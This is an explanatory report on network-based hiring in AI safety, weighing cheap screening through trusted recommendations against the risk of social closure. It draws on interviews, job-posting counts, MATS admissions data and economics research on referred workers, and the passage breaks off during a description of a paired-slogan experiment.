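# Network-based hiring in AI safety: efficient screening or costly closure?

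## What is network-based hiring in AI safety, and how common is it?

Network-based hiring means filling a post through prior acquaintance, a shared programme or a trusted person's recommendation. Employers in every profession do some of it, but people argue about it more than most in AI safety, the field that works to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. They do so because the field is small and young, has no agreed qualification, and grew out of communities whose members often knew one another before they became colleagues. Defenders consider network-based hiring a cheap and well-informed way to choose staff, while critics object that it lets a small circle give jobs, and with them influence over an important technology, to its own members.

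### The field and its employers

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have teams that test those systems and study how to make them behave as intended. Non-profits do research, work on policy, campaign or train newcomers, and some university groups also do research. Governments have set up specialist bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. A few funders, mostly philanthropic foundations, pay for much of the non-profit work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Zurek's review of what people in the field had published about hiring, cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. Zurek thinks that one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money.

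Stephen McAleese, in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, counted about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The total is rough because McAleese found the organisations with an AI search tool and estimated their staff from their websites. The list includes Apart Research twice. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence objected that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed for the centre did relevant work. An academic reader thought the overall total too low, since many researchers outside safety organisations do safety work without calling it that. McAleese largely accepted both points. In spring 2026, Zurek found no reliable count for that year. Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that the people working on safety at AI companies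 might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

About four in five of the technical organisations on McAleese's list have ten or fewer full-time staff. At that size, one bad hire is a tenth or more of the workforce, and the organisation is unlikely to have a recruitment department.

Many of the field's early members came from two communities, effective altruism and the rationalist community. Effective altruism is a movement, dating from around 2010, whose followers try to use evidence and careful reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The rationalist community grew up around the website LessWrong, where people discussed how to reason better and where worry about advanced AI was common long before it was respectable. According to one contributor to the debate in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, these communities played a substantial part in founding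 DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. An interviewee in Uladzislau Linnik and Enisa Ismaili's *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) said that hiring in the field still relies on signals from its effective altruist and academic origins.

### Four ways into a job

The simplest channel is direct acquaintance, where the employer approaches someone it already knows, such as a former colleague or a person its director met at a conference. In a referral, someone the employer knows recommends a candidate the employer may never have met, as when a departing employee suggests a successor.

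A fellowship in this field is a temporary programme, usually lasting a few months, in which newcomers carry out a project under a mentor. MATS is the best known. Employers then recruit people who finish, having had months to watch them work, which is why MATS Research describes fellowships as hiring pipelines. Finally, in an open round, the employer advertises the post, anyone may apply, and the employer assesses every applicant, often with a work test (a sample task from the job).

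Network-based hiring includes hiring through acquaintances, referrals and fellowships. Fellowships don't fit the category neatly because most choose their participants by open competition. Zurek reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that 2,000 to 2,500 people should complete one in 2026. A fellowship in effect moves the open round of hiring earlier and has another organisation run it. People with no contacts can get in this way if they can spare the months it takes and have the research skills that most fellowships look for.

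Employers mix these channels when they hire. An employer may advertise a job, urge a few acquaintances to apply, and call a trusted colleague about the finalists. A candidate who was recommended may still have to take a work test. People disagree about whether those outside the network should hear of a job at all, and how much a known name should count once the applications are in. Very few people in the debate want to abolish either references or advertisements.

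### How common is it?

Nobody has published a representative figure for how common network-based hiring is in AI safety. Producing one would require a sample of hires from across the field, with a record of how each person came into contact with the employer and whether the two had met before. The available evidence consists of a few interviews, several collections of job advertisements, and the advice employers give candidates.

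The most direct evidence comes from the first of Linnik and Ismaili's two studies, also published in 2026. They approached about 20 organisations, aiming to reach the people who ran operations and hiring. Twelve replied, and the results are based on seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written response. Most participants worked in governance or in field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people for the field. The questions were about generalist roles in operations, organisation-building and research management. Four participants said that personal connections were their most common hiring channel, and Linnik and Ismaili inferred the same from the answers of all but one of the others. Several participants had tried open hiring rounds and had received few applications, or applications from people without context, meaning knowledge of the field's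 ideas, people and vocabulary.

That is a small base, and we can learn almost nothing from it about how technical researchers or company staff find work. Linnik and Ismaili report that the pattern came up without prompting, but their list of interview topics began with hiring channels and explicitly included referrals. They also disclose that they were both trying to move into generalist roles and expected those roles to be hard to get into. They call their findings directional. Still, the participants do the hiring themselves and had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much they rely on friends and colleagues. One leader of a small research organisation did not see this reliance as a problem; a referral had recently filled an operations post that the organisation had struggled to fill.

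Zurek similarly concluded that personal connections seem to be the most promising way into generalist jobs, since fellowships mostly select for research skills. Zurek's review is not fully independent support, because Linnik and Ismaili both gave feedback on it and all three drew on much the same conversations within the field.

Job advertisements, however, suggest that the field does not hire only through personal networks. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), Zurek analysed three years of AI safety and security postings, up to March 2026, from 540 organisations on the job board of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. AI companies placed 645 of them, 53 non-governmental organisations placed 440, public institutions 386 and universities 229. The UK AI Security Institute alone placed 215.

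But the list can't show what share of jobs are advertised, because the total number of jobs is unknown. Zurek writes that employers fill many positions in closed rounds, without a public posting, and expects leadership and senior jobs to be the worst covered. Advertisements also don't show who was hired, and even an open round may end with the director hiring a friend.

Other counts of job postings also miss unadvertised hiring. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) took listings directly from employers' recruitment systems and found 69 open posts at eight organisations on 17 June 2026. About 46% had an explicitly senior title, and only 6% were within reach of early-career candidates. It adds that much senior and network hiring is never posted. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* likewise says that senior roles may not often be publicly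 advertised, but neither source measures how much hiring goes unadvertised.

In Linnik and Ismaili's second study, hiring managers described receiving hundreds of applications for single advertised posts, and 670 in one case. The study drew on 25 new interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with organisation leaders and talent specialists. This finding seems to conflict with the complaint in their first study that open rounds brought in few people. Part of the explanation may be that few of the many applicants are suitable. Zurek heard that many generalist openings draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations. An employer with that experience could easily advertise a job, read several hundred applications, and then appoint someone it already knew.

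Leaders' advice to job-seekers also suggests that personal connections matter. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) summarises answers from 38 people running organisations in the field. They recommended taking courses and fellowships, publishing work, and attending events and getting to know people, especially in Washington DC. These answers reflect what the leaders think helps candidates, but don't show whom they hired.

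On this evidence, personal connections are probably the main route into generalist jobs at small governance and field-building organisations. Fellowships matter a great deal for technical research. It is unclear whether network hiring dominates at AI companies and government institutes, which advertise hundreds of posts.

### Efficiency and closure

The case for network hiring is that it helps employers assess qualities they cannot easily see. Employers in this field want people who care enough about reducing risks from AI that it guides their decisions at work, which is often called mission alignment. They also want discretion with sensitive information and good judgment when feedback is slow or absent. A stranger's application shows little of this and takes time to read. A colleague who has worked with the candidate for a year has already seen much of it, and risks some reputation by making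 the recommendation. If that colleague is honest and perceptive, one conversation can replace many hours of testing. The benefit could be considerable in a team of eight, where a poor hire does damage for months.

The opposing case borrows the concept of social closure from sociology. Max Weber, in *Economy and Society* (1922), described how people competing for a livelihood seize on some visible characteristic of their rivals, such as language, religion or origin, as grounds for excluding them. Frank Parkin developed the idea in *Marxism and Class Theory* (1979), defining closure as a group's attempt to increase its own rewards by limiting access to resources and opportunities to a restricted circle of eligible people. He considered educational credentials one of the main modern means of closure. AI safety has few credentials of its own, and critics think that acquaintance restricts access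 in the same way.

Weber and Parkin both wrote about closure by groups pursuing their own interests. Hardly anyone accuses AI safety employers of that, so applying the term to them means extending it to restriction that nobody intends. Homophily, the tendency of people to associate with and recommend people like themselves, makes this extension plausible. If staff recommend people who resemble them, and the new recruits do the same, a group can reproduce itself for years without anyone deciding that it should. Critics argue that employers therefore overlook capable outsiders and never find out, because they keep no record of people they didn't think of. They also argue that the same assumptions and mistakes recur across the field because many organisations draw on the same circle, and that officials and scientists elsewhere notice how closed the field is and trust it less.

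The cases for and against network-based hiring could both be right. An employer that hires a colleague's friend keeps all of the savings. Most of the harm that critics describe falls on rejected candidates, other organisations, or the field's reputation, and does not appear in the employer's accounts.

### How the dispute arose

The argument began with grants in 2019, when a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, described effective altruism as "vetting-constrained". The movement had billions of dollars and many talented people who could not find work in it. By the writer's estimate, it also had 10 to 20 young organisations that would have used the money to hire them. It lacked the ability to tell who could be relied on. Anyone who delegates a task needs a way to judge whether the other person can do it, and in effective altruism a few overstretched grantmakers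 did most of that judging.

The evidence was anecdotal. One start-up reported that a funder had turned it down, explaining that it lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects and so relied more on references. Another had contacted at least four funders, three of whom deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its decision. A fund manager replied with a contrary experience. The manager's fund had previously found all its grants through its personal network. When it first invited applications, it received fewer than expected and funded roughly a quarter of them. It had time to spare for vetting but lacked good projects.

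Whatever the truth about grants in 2019, the same mechanism applies to jobs. An assessor who lacks the time or knowledge to judge a candidate directly will ask who vouches for them. Defenders of network hiring consider this a sensible way to save effort, but it is the main obstacle for candidates whom nobody in the right circle knows.

In 2022 another writer on the same forum criticized the reliance on personal connections, drawing mostly on experience of the part of effective altruism concerned with existential risk. The writer said that several large donors took no open applications and that funders and grantees often had close social ties, and doubted that many physicists share a house with the person who evaluates their grants. The writer argued that relying on such ties discourages criticism, keeps the community homogeneous, leaves it open to abuse of trust, and will stop working as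 the community grows. The writer wanted hiring managers to advertise in more places, and accepted that they could require belief in the mission, but said they should stop assuming that only effective altruists believed in it.

The writer was confident about these harms but much less confident that effective altruism relied on connections more than other communities do, a claim for which there was no comparative data. Two of the original examples needed correcting within days. One reader objected that members of the movement bring useful ways of thinking as well as commitment, and that organizations shouldn't risk making worse hires to please outside critics. The writer replied that about half of the apparent similarity in thinking was shared jargon and ways of speaking.

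In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025), Siobhan Ball proposed that employers hold fewer open hiring rounds because so many committed people were available. She had applied for about 25 jobs at effective altruist organisations since January. Each job had drawn hundreds of candidates, and one had drawn more than 1,200. If she were hiring, she would exhaust her professional network before opening a round, because anyone in it had probably earned their place. For a mid-level communications job, she would take 10 to 15 names from a directory of job-seekers, interview a few and make an offer.

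Several people with hiring experience defended open rounds. One said that networks are a good source of candidates but also form through a preference for "people like us", whereas anyone can answer an advertisement. A recruiter in animal advocacy argued against a return to network hiring even though their organisation stood to gain from it. But one commenter distrusted open rounds because they reward skill at writing résumés, and thought recommendations were far more informative.

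The exchange concerned effective altruism as a whole, so it bears only partly on AI safety. To resolve it, the two sides would have to settle how much better the winner of a long search is than an adequate person already at hand. A commenter cited a survey in which leaders of effective altruist organisations put the gap between their first and second choices at a median of $50,000 for junior posts and $225,000 for senior ones. Ball dismissed the survey because only seven people had answered. Another reader doubted that hiring processes are precise enough to identify the best candidate, because somebody else might well come top if the same applicants repeated the process with different questions.

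The recruiter then said that a wrong appointment costs three to five times as much as a hiring round, and that network hiring makes one more likely. Ball accepted the multiple for the sake of argument and calculated that the savings from network hiring would still outweigh the losses unless more than 15 to 20% of appointments were wrong. That threshold should apply only to the extra wrong appointments that network hiring causes, since open rounds produce some too. Ball said she would change her mind if someone could show that the increase was large enough to cancel the savings, but nobody in the discussion had the figure.

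## Why might a trusted network screen candidates more cheaply?

Siobhan Ball defended network hiring mainly by arguing that open rounds are expensive. Employers in AI safety often go further and claim that a trusted colleague's word is better evidence about a candidate than anything a stranger can put in an application. If they are right, network hiring both saves time and prevents hiring mistakes.

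Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team called Dovetail, compared vetting strangers and acquaintances in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. When a random person applies, his reaction is "Well, now I have to vet you." With someone he already knows, "it's just so much easier." Altair was talking about effort, and did not claim that the people he knew turned out to be better researchers. Vetting an acquaintance is easier partly because the recruiter has already done some of it. The recruiter may also feel less need to vet an acquaintance, but vetting less for that reason is not a real saving.

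### What an application leaves out

AI safety has no equivalent of the medical licence and years of supervised training that a hospital can rely on when it hires a surgeon, and few people have been in the field long enough to build up a record. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, reports in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* that hiring managers therefore looked for strong work in other fields and signs that the person cared about risks from AI. Above all, they wanted people who could lead work without much help. A CV is poor evidence of this because it can show that somebody worked on a large software system, but not who made the decisions or how often a manager had to step in.

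For a time, employers could take a completed fellowship connected with effective altruism as a sign that a person shared their values and knew the basics. According to Linnik and Ismaili's first study, *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026), that signal has become less reliable as the field has grown apart from effective altruism, and nothing has properly replaced it. They also found that managers who have spent their careers inside the field struggle to interpret a background in consulting, government or industry. That may be the managers' failing, but they still learn nothing from a credential they can't interpret. Impressive credentials don't always predict good performance, either. In Linnik and Ismaili's later interviews, one organisation reported that candidates with excellent operations résumés had done surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with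 a less obvious background had done very well.

A former colleague can fill many of these gaps. After several months on a shared project, they know whether the candidate chose sensible problems, noticed their own errors, finished long pieces of writing and asked for help at the right time. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who had hired many people within a few weeks considered such recommendations the only shortcut. But the contacts who introduced promising people to the writer had almost never worked with them. The writer would have traded at least five of these introductions for one from somebody who had. Hiring on friendship or general reputation had gone less well, though the writer admitted that this was only anecdote.

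If the writer is right, the efficiency case mainly supports recommendations from people who have seen the candidate's work. It gives much less support to hiring someone the director met at a conference, which is also network-based hiring.

### What keeps recommenders honest

A colleague who knows a candidate's weaknesses may still keep quiet about them. In *Reputation, Competition, and Lies in Labor Market Recommendations*, Câmara, Jia and Raffiee (2022) point out that referrals lead to better hires only if recommenders know more than the employer and tell the truth. They built a mathematical model of recommenders' temptation to lie.

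In the model, an adviser knows whether a candidate is good or bad, and gains personally if the firm hires the candidate. The firm suspects a bias but doesn't know its size. It compares the recommended candidate with an outsider whose quality it can see, and hires whichever it expects to be better. If the firm hires the adviser's candidate, the adviser's reputation later rises or falls with the candidate's performance. The adviser therefore always recommends a good candidate, and recommends a bad one only when the personal gain outweighs the expected damage to their reputation. Câmara and colleagues assume that reputation is slow to build and quick to lose, so a respected adviser has more to lose from a lie than a less trusted one. As a result, respected advisers lie less, and firms have reason to trust them more.

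AI safety looks like a good setting for this mechanism because the field is small, the same people deal with each other repeatedly, and a recommender whose candidate fails will probably hear about it. But in the model, advisers lie less to firms that can attract strong outside candidates, because a dishonest recommendation is then less likely to win the job. By the same reasoning, an employer that stops holding open rounds makes it more tempting to recommend a mediocre friend.

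The model also leaves out honest mistakes, since it assumes advisers know for certain how good their candidates are. In AI safety, honest mistakes may well be the larger problem. A mistaken recommendation can hurt the recommender's reputation only if somebody discovers the error and traces it back to them. But it can take years to learn whether a piece of research is useful, and by then nobody may remember who recommended its author.

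### Scarce supervisors

Employers in this field have a particular reason to fear a bad hire. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for the fellowship programme MATS. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and they included AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety organisations, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most interviews concerned technical research, and fewer covered governance. Teichman also analysed the interviews, and described the result as a non-quantitative synthesis of impressions from them.

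The central complaint was a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. A senior researcher can guide only so many juniors well, so an organisation with money for more staff may have nobody to train them. Such organisations try to hire people who need very little supervision. MATS concluded that the shortage makes "direct collaboration experience with a calibrated reference the dominant hiring signal". A calibrated reference comes from someone whose standards the employer knows, so the employer can tell strong praise from routine praise. Generic academic references carried little weight because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

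Suppose a senior researcher can supervise three juniors, and one turns out to need constant help. The employer loses that junior's output and much of the supervision the other two should get. It has to find out who would need that much help before hiring them, and a former supervisor is the person most likely to know. Linnik and Ismaili heard that some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. But an empty post has drawbacks too, and several of the experienced applicants the pair interviewed doubted that so much caution still made sense.

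MATS recorded what employers believe about references, but it didn't follow the people they hired or compare those who had a trusted reference with those who didn't. MATS also has an interest in the finding, because its mentors write the kind of reference that the interviewees valued. The interviewees also said this evidence was limited, because three-month fellowship projects were often too short to distinguish researchers who could work independently from those who did well only under close supervision, which is the distinction employers most want to make. Some asked for longer periods of observation, while others preferred four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people.

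The shortage of supervisors is worse in some places than in others. MATS expected to have room for 80 fellows in its winter 2024–25 programme, but the 87 people who applied to be mentors asked for 223 in total. Many researchers were evidently willing to supervise someone for a few months, though a permanent employee is a longer commitment. At some of the larger organisations in Teichman's interviews, internal headcount limits prevented growth even where there was clearly capacity for it.

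### A worked example

The value of a recommendation depends on how much more often suitable people receive one than unsuitable people do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, makes this precise. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that one candidate in ten is suitable for a job, and that an employer reading written applications passes 60% of the suitable candidates and 20% of the unsuitable ones. The probability that a candidate who passes is suitable is then

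(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%.

Now suppose that a trusted colleague would also recommend 60% of the suitable candidates, but only 5% of the unsuitable ones. The probability becomes

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.105 = 57%.

If everyone who gets this far needs ten more hours of interviews and tests, the employer spends 40 hours for each suitable person it finds through applications and 17.5 hours for each one it finds through recommendations.

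In a pool of 1,000 candidates, applications and recommendations each find 60 of the 100 suitable people, but applications also let through 180 unsuitable people, while recommendations let through 45. The employer has fewer unsuitable people to screen out only because colleagues are willing to withhold recommendations, so professors who recommend all their students don't reduce that work.

The table shows what happens when the numbers change.

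| Route | Suitable people who pass | Unsuitable people who pass | Share of passes who are suitable | Hours of vetting per suitable person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written application | 60% | 20% | 25% | 40 |
| Discerning recommender | 60% | 5% | 57% | 17.5 |
| Recommender who is no more discerning than the application | 60% | 20% | 25% | 40 |
| Recommender who cannot tell the two groups apart | 60% | 60% | 10% | 100 |
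| Written application, if AI helps weak candidates to pass | 60% | 50% | 12% | 85 |

If a recommender can't tell suitable candidates from unsuitable ones, the employer still has one suitable candidate in ten, a worse result than the written application gives. *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets* (2020), a theoretical economics paper, makes the general point in a footnote that if neither referrals nor open applications reveal anything about workers, all hires have the same expected value.

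The hours spent per suitable person also don't show how many people the network reaches. A colleague who knows far fewer candidates might recommend 6% of the suitable ones and 0.5% of the unsuitable ones. The employer would still spend 17.5 hours per suitable person, but it would never hear of 94 of the 100 suitable people in the pool.

Nobody has measured these percentages for AI safety jobs. The nearest evidence comes from MATS's admissions records. In the summer 2026 round, mentors ranked the applicants they were willing to take. They ranked 19.6% of those with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of the rest, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026). Part of that gap arises because many applicants rejected at an early stage had given no referees.

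Its link to better work is less clear. For the previous cohort, MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* (2026) compares fellows' referees with the ratings mentors gave the fellows during the programme. Fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of ten, against 7.31 for the others. But among the 59 fellows with full data, knowing whether a fellow had such a referee didn't improve predictions based on reviewers' scores. This is a weak test, because the sample is small, includes only people who had won a place, and records where the referee worked but not what the referee wrote. Other industries have much better data on how referred workers perform.

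### Volume and AI-written applications

Open rounds have become harder to run because more people apply and each application reveals less. Linnik and Ismaili give reading times from 30 seconds for a CV to about five minutes for a candidate. At five minutes each, the 670 applications for one post would take 56 hours to read. At 30 seconds each, they would take less than six hours, but a reader can learn little about a person's judgment in that time. *Hiring Specialist*, a job advertisement from the Centre for the Governance of AI, mentions the problem of finding the top 30 candidates among 15,000 applications. Reading those for five minutes each would take one person about 31 weeks of full-time work. Zurek suggested in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that fellowships with thousands of applicants may choose less well because their reviewers have so little time.

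Vetting also takes longer when easy applications swell the pool. If only one candidate in a hundred is suitable, the written application in the example requires 340 hours of further vetting per suitable person, compared with 92.5 hours for the good recommendation. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because they assume that the extra candidates are as likely to get past a reader as the earlier ones were. But a reader can reject many of them at a glance.

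Participants in Linnik and Ismaili's first study complained that generative AI has made applying so easy that an application no longer shows real interest, nor does good writing in it show that the applicant can think clearly. In their second study, recruiters described résumés that matched the job description too exactly to be genuine. Some of the applicants couldn't discuss the experience listed on their résumés when they got on a call.

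The best evidence on this comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post small coding jobs and freelancers reply with a short proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used a language model to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. They scored about 960,000 proposals from before large language models came into wide use and several hundred thousand from after. In the earlier period, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as a price cut of about $26, when prices ran from $30 to $250. Better proposals took more effort, and freelancers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. In the later period, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would succeed.

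Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers could learn nothing about workers' ability from written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied an AI cover-letter tool on the same website and found that the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51%. In *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved the letters of weaker applicants most, but mainly in standard passages that recruiters cared little about. These applicants therefore got no more interviews. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. The paper concludes that language models make cover letters less informative overall.

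Small coding jobs differ greatly from research posts. Proposals on Freelancer.com averaged 89 words and took about a minute and a half, whereas AI safety employers ask for essays, CVs and references. Employers in Galdin and Silbert's simulation were very slightly better off overall, because the fall in wages more than made up for the weaker workers, but a safety organisation that hires one researcher at a set salary doesn't save on wages in this way.

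MATS's records suggest a milder effect in AI safety. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* (2026) reports that a detection program flagged at least one answer as AI-written for 37% of 2,104 applicants. For the essay question with the most answers, mentors later ranked 5.1% of the applicants whose text the program flagged and 9.7% of those whose text it judged to be human. So selectors could still learn something from the applications, and heavy use of AI was a mildly bad sign. Such programs make mistakes, especially with people writing in a second language. MATS could not tell whether reviewers had marked text down for being AI-written or the text was simply worse.

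Even a genuine application only partly predicts how well a candidate will perform. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026), application data accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings across three successive cohorts, each with between 55 and 67 fellows. These figures exclude rejected applicants, so they understate how well an application separates strong candidates from very weak ones. But a statistical model with several predictors and so few people tends to look more accurate than it is. In an overview of its admissions data, MATS (2026) called selection from applications "fundamentally noisy" and warned against expecting much from refinements to the process.

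If AI can write a convincing application essay, employers have reason to want evidence that is harder to fake, but that doesn't by itself make recommendations strong evidence. A live interview or a supervised work test could supply such evidence as well as a colleague could, and AI can also write a letter of recommendation. A conversation with the referee is harder to fake than a letter and lets the employer ask follow-up questions.

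### The cost of keeping a network

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing risks from AI, makes a different argument for using personal connections. In its published hiring advice, it criticises the usual approach of advertising a post, waiting, and choosing the best applicant, because the best people for the job probably won't apply. It recommends searching employees' networks, asking fellowships and careers organisations for shortlists, and asking well-connected people for suggestions on a call or over coffee, since people rarely stop to think of names when they answer an email.

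The question should also be specific. SaferAI suggests asking which of the researchers someone has worked with is best at identifying strategic questions and building a research agenda around them, because asking for the best risk-modelling researcher they know is too vague. The specific wording directs people to the shared experience that MATS's interviewees valued, and makes routine praise less useful as an answer. SaferAI also suggests asking each person for the best candidate they know, then putting the same question to that candidate, and so on. The author had doubted that this would work, but it led to many calls with people who did not want to move and were happy to suggest others.

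The author doesn't say how many hires resulted, and the advice is about finding candidates, not assessing them. The method also takes a lot of time. SaferAI suggests keeping a database of impressive people and staying in touch with them, for years if necessary. A manager may have to meet a strong prospect three or four times before they formally become a candidate. The author cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who advises founders to spend a third to half of their working hours on hiring.

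Screening through a network looks cheap partly because other people have already gathered and funded the information. MATS calls its selection process a "chain of trust": it chooses advisers, who choose mentors, who choose fellows, so its staff don't need to be experts in every branch of research. An employer that later calls a mentor about a fellow benefits from all those judgments and from months of observation, which took the mentor's time and MATS's donors' money. An employer that knows no mentors, or doesn't know which of them to believe, has to spend months building those relationships before it can save any time.

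## Do people hired through referrals perform better?

Hiring through a network saves money only if the people hired are at least as good as those the employer would otherwise have hired. The best evidence comes from outside AI safety, often from companies that record who referred whom. Economists have found fairly consistently that referred workers stay in their jobs longer. It is less clear whether they do better work, largely because employers don't hold referred and non-referred candidates to the same standard.

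### Personnel records from nine firms

Burks, Cowgill and colleagues (2015), in *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals*, used personnel data from nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high-tech. Referred and non-referred workers had similar skills and, on most measures, similar productivity. But referred truck drivers had fewer accidents, and referred high-tech workers produced more patents. Referred workers were also much less likely to quit and earned slightly more.

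For the call centres and the trucking business, Burks and colleagues could also estimate the profit from each worker. Pieper, Trevor and colleagues (2017), in *Referral Hire Presence Implications for Referrer Turnover and Job Performance*, cite this estimate as 21% to 39% more profit from referred workers. The difference came mainly from lower turnover and cheaper recruitment.

The patent result is the most relevant to a research field, since patents at least reflect inventive work. But they are a poor guide to judgment, because patent counts don't show whether a researcher abandons unpromising projects early, which a safety team may badly want.

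Studies of single employers reach different conclusions about whether referred workers perform better. *Why the Referential Treatment?* (Pallais and Sands, 2016) cites one study in which referred call-centre workers outperformed their colleagues and a 1990 study in which referred bank tellers did worse. Pieper and colleagues, however, cite the same 1990 study as evidence that referred workers do better. Mitchell Hoffman, one of Burks's co-authors, describes mixed productivity findings in his IZA World of Labor review, *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries*. By contrast, studies have found lower turnover among referred workers in American, German and online labour markets.

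### Why comparing hired workers misleads

Recommendations could be informative despite these conflicting results. An employer who rightly treats a recommendation as evidence of ability will hire some referred candidates whose CVs alone would not have been enough, while non-referred candidates will need stronger CVs. The two groups of hires may then perform equally well, because the employer has already taken the recommendation into account. If the employer gives recommendations too much weight, referred hires may even perform worse than other hires, although referred applicants are better on average.

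Employers do treat referred and non-referred candidates differently. *Do Informal Referrals Lead to Better Matches?* (Brown, Setren and Topa, 2014) covers an American financial company where referred candidates made up 6% of applicants, 21% of interviewees and 29% of hires. Among interviewees, referred candidates were about 14 percentage points more likely to get an offer than those who had applied through an internet job board.

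The MATS comparison of fellows with and without a referee at an AI safety organisation has the same problem, because it includes only applicants whom mentors chose.

### Hiring everyone who applied

Pallais and Sands avoided the problem by becoming the employer and hiring nearly every applicant. In 2013 they recruited experienced freelancers in the Philippines through oDesk, a website for remote work, and asked them to recommend up to three others, without paying for recommendations. They invited the recommended people and a random sample of other Filipino freelancers to apply, and hired everyone who applied and asked for $3 an hour or less. They left out any recommended person who had ever worked in the same room as the recommender.

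In the first job, 435 people had to visit a website about airline flights and answer simple questions on six days out of 12. Referred workers whose recommenders would never see their results submitted answers on 76% of days, 13 percentage points more often than non-referred workers. When Pallais and Sands invited everyone to continue, 95% of these referred workers reapplied, compared with about 73% of non-referred workers.

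The referred workers had better CVs on average, with more experience on the site and higher ratings from past employers. But adjusting for these and other differences hardly changed the gap in submissions, so the recommendation contained information that the CV did not. Pallais and Sands also used the first five days of work as a rough substitute for a job test. Among people with the same record on those days, referred workers were still 17 percentage points more likely to submit on the sixth.

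Referred workers might also have worked harder to avoid embarrassing a friend. To check, Pallais and Sands sent half of the recommenders daily reports on the person they had recommended, and implied that the recommenders' own chances of promotion depended on the results. Many of these recommenders wrote back to apologise for missed days and promised to encourage their friends. Yet their friends did not perform significantly better than referred workers whose recommenders received no reports, though Pallais and Sands could not exclude some effect early in the job.

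Four months later, the researchers set up what looked like a different firm and offered all 435 people another job, answering questions about musicians' Twitter accounts on five consecutive days. They did not contact the recommenders. Of the 265 people who accepted, those who had been recommended for the earlier job submitted work on 76% of days, 11 percentage points more than the rest. They were also 20 percentage points more likely to want to continue. The recommended workers evidently differed from the rest in some lasting way, mainly in being more reliable. The difference in the share of questions answered correctly was small and not statistically significant.

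Even so, whether someone had been referred was a poor predictor of how they would perform. It accounted for just over 1% of the variation in whether people submitted work in the second job, compared with about a quarter for the details on their CVs.

Productive workers also recommended productive people, while those recommended by the worst-performing fifth of recommenders did worse than non-referred workers. Recommenders who knew the person well tended to suggest people who looked weaker on paper but performed better than their CVs predicted. This is somewhat more favourable to friends' recommendations than the experience of the Effective Altruism Forum writer who found friendship a poor basis for hiring. But these friends only had to know whether someone would turn up and finish simple work, which a friend can know without having worked with them.

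### How much a recommendation adds to a CV

Pallais and Sands used the flight-website data to simulate an employer that hires the half of its applicants it expects to perform best. They varied what the employer knew. The last three columns show the share of days on which people submitted work.

| What the employer knows | Referred applicants hired | Other applicants hired | Referred hires | Other hires | All hires |
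|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV only | 58% | 39% | 83% | 70% | 78.5% |
| Who was referred, but no CV | 85% | 0% | 77% | none hired | 77.5% |
| Both | 79% | 9% | 79% | 76% | 79.1% |
| Nothing: everyone hired | 100% | 100% | 77% | 63% | 71% |

If an employer saw only CVs, the referred workers it hired would submit work 13 percentage points more often than its other hires. If it also knew who had been referred, the gap would shrink to three points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Someone studying only the staff hired with that knowledge could easily but wrongly conclude that referrals were uninformative, because the employer had already used the information when hiring.

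The last column supports part of the efficiency case. The employer could have skipped reading CVs and hired nearly as good a workforce by knowing only who was referred. But once it had read the CVs, learning who was referred raised the submission rate by only 0.6 points, from 78.5% to 79.1%, and cut the share of non-referred applicants who got a job from 39% to 9%.

An AI safety employer choosing one person from several hundred faces a different problem from one hiring half of its applicants. A recommendation could be more useful when the employer must pick an excellent candidate from several good ones, but the simulation can't settle whether it is. The simulation does show that real information can add little to what an employer already knows. Defenders of network hiring therefore need evidence of how much a colleague's opinion adds once the employer has read the application and assessed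 the candidate's work.

### Working beside the person who recommended you

A referral may also help because two people who know each other work well together. In another experiment by Pallais and Sands, pairs of freelancers wrote slogans for public-service announcements. Each partner received a different requirement, such as making the slogan exactly three words long or writing it entirely in capitals. Both partners had to submit the same slogan, so they had to talk to each other to meet both requirements.

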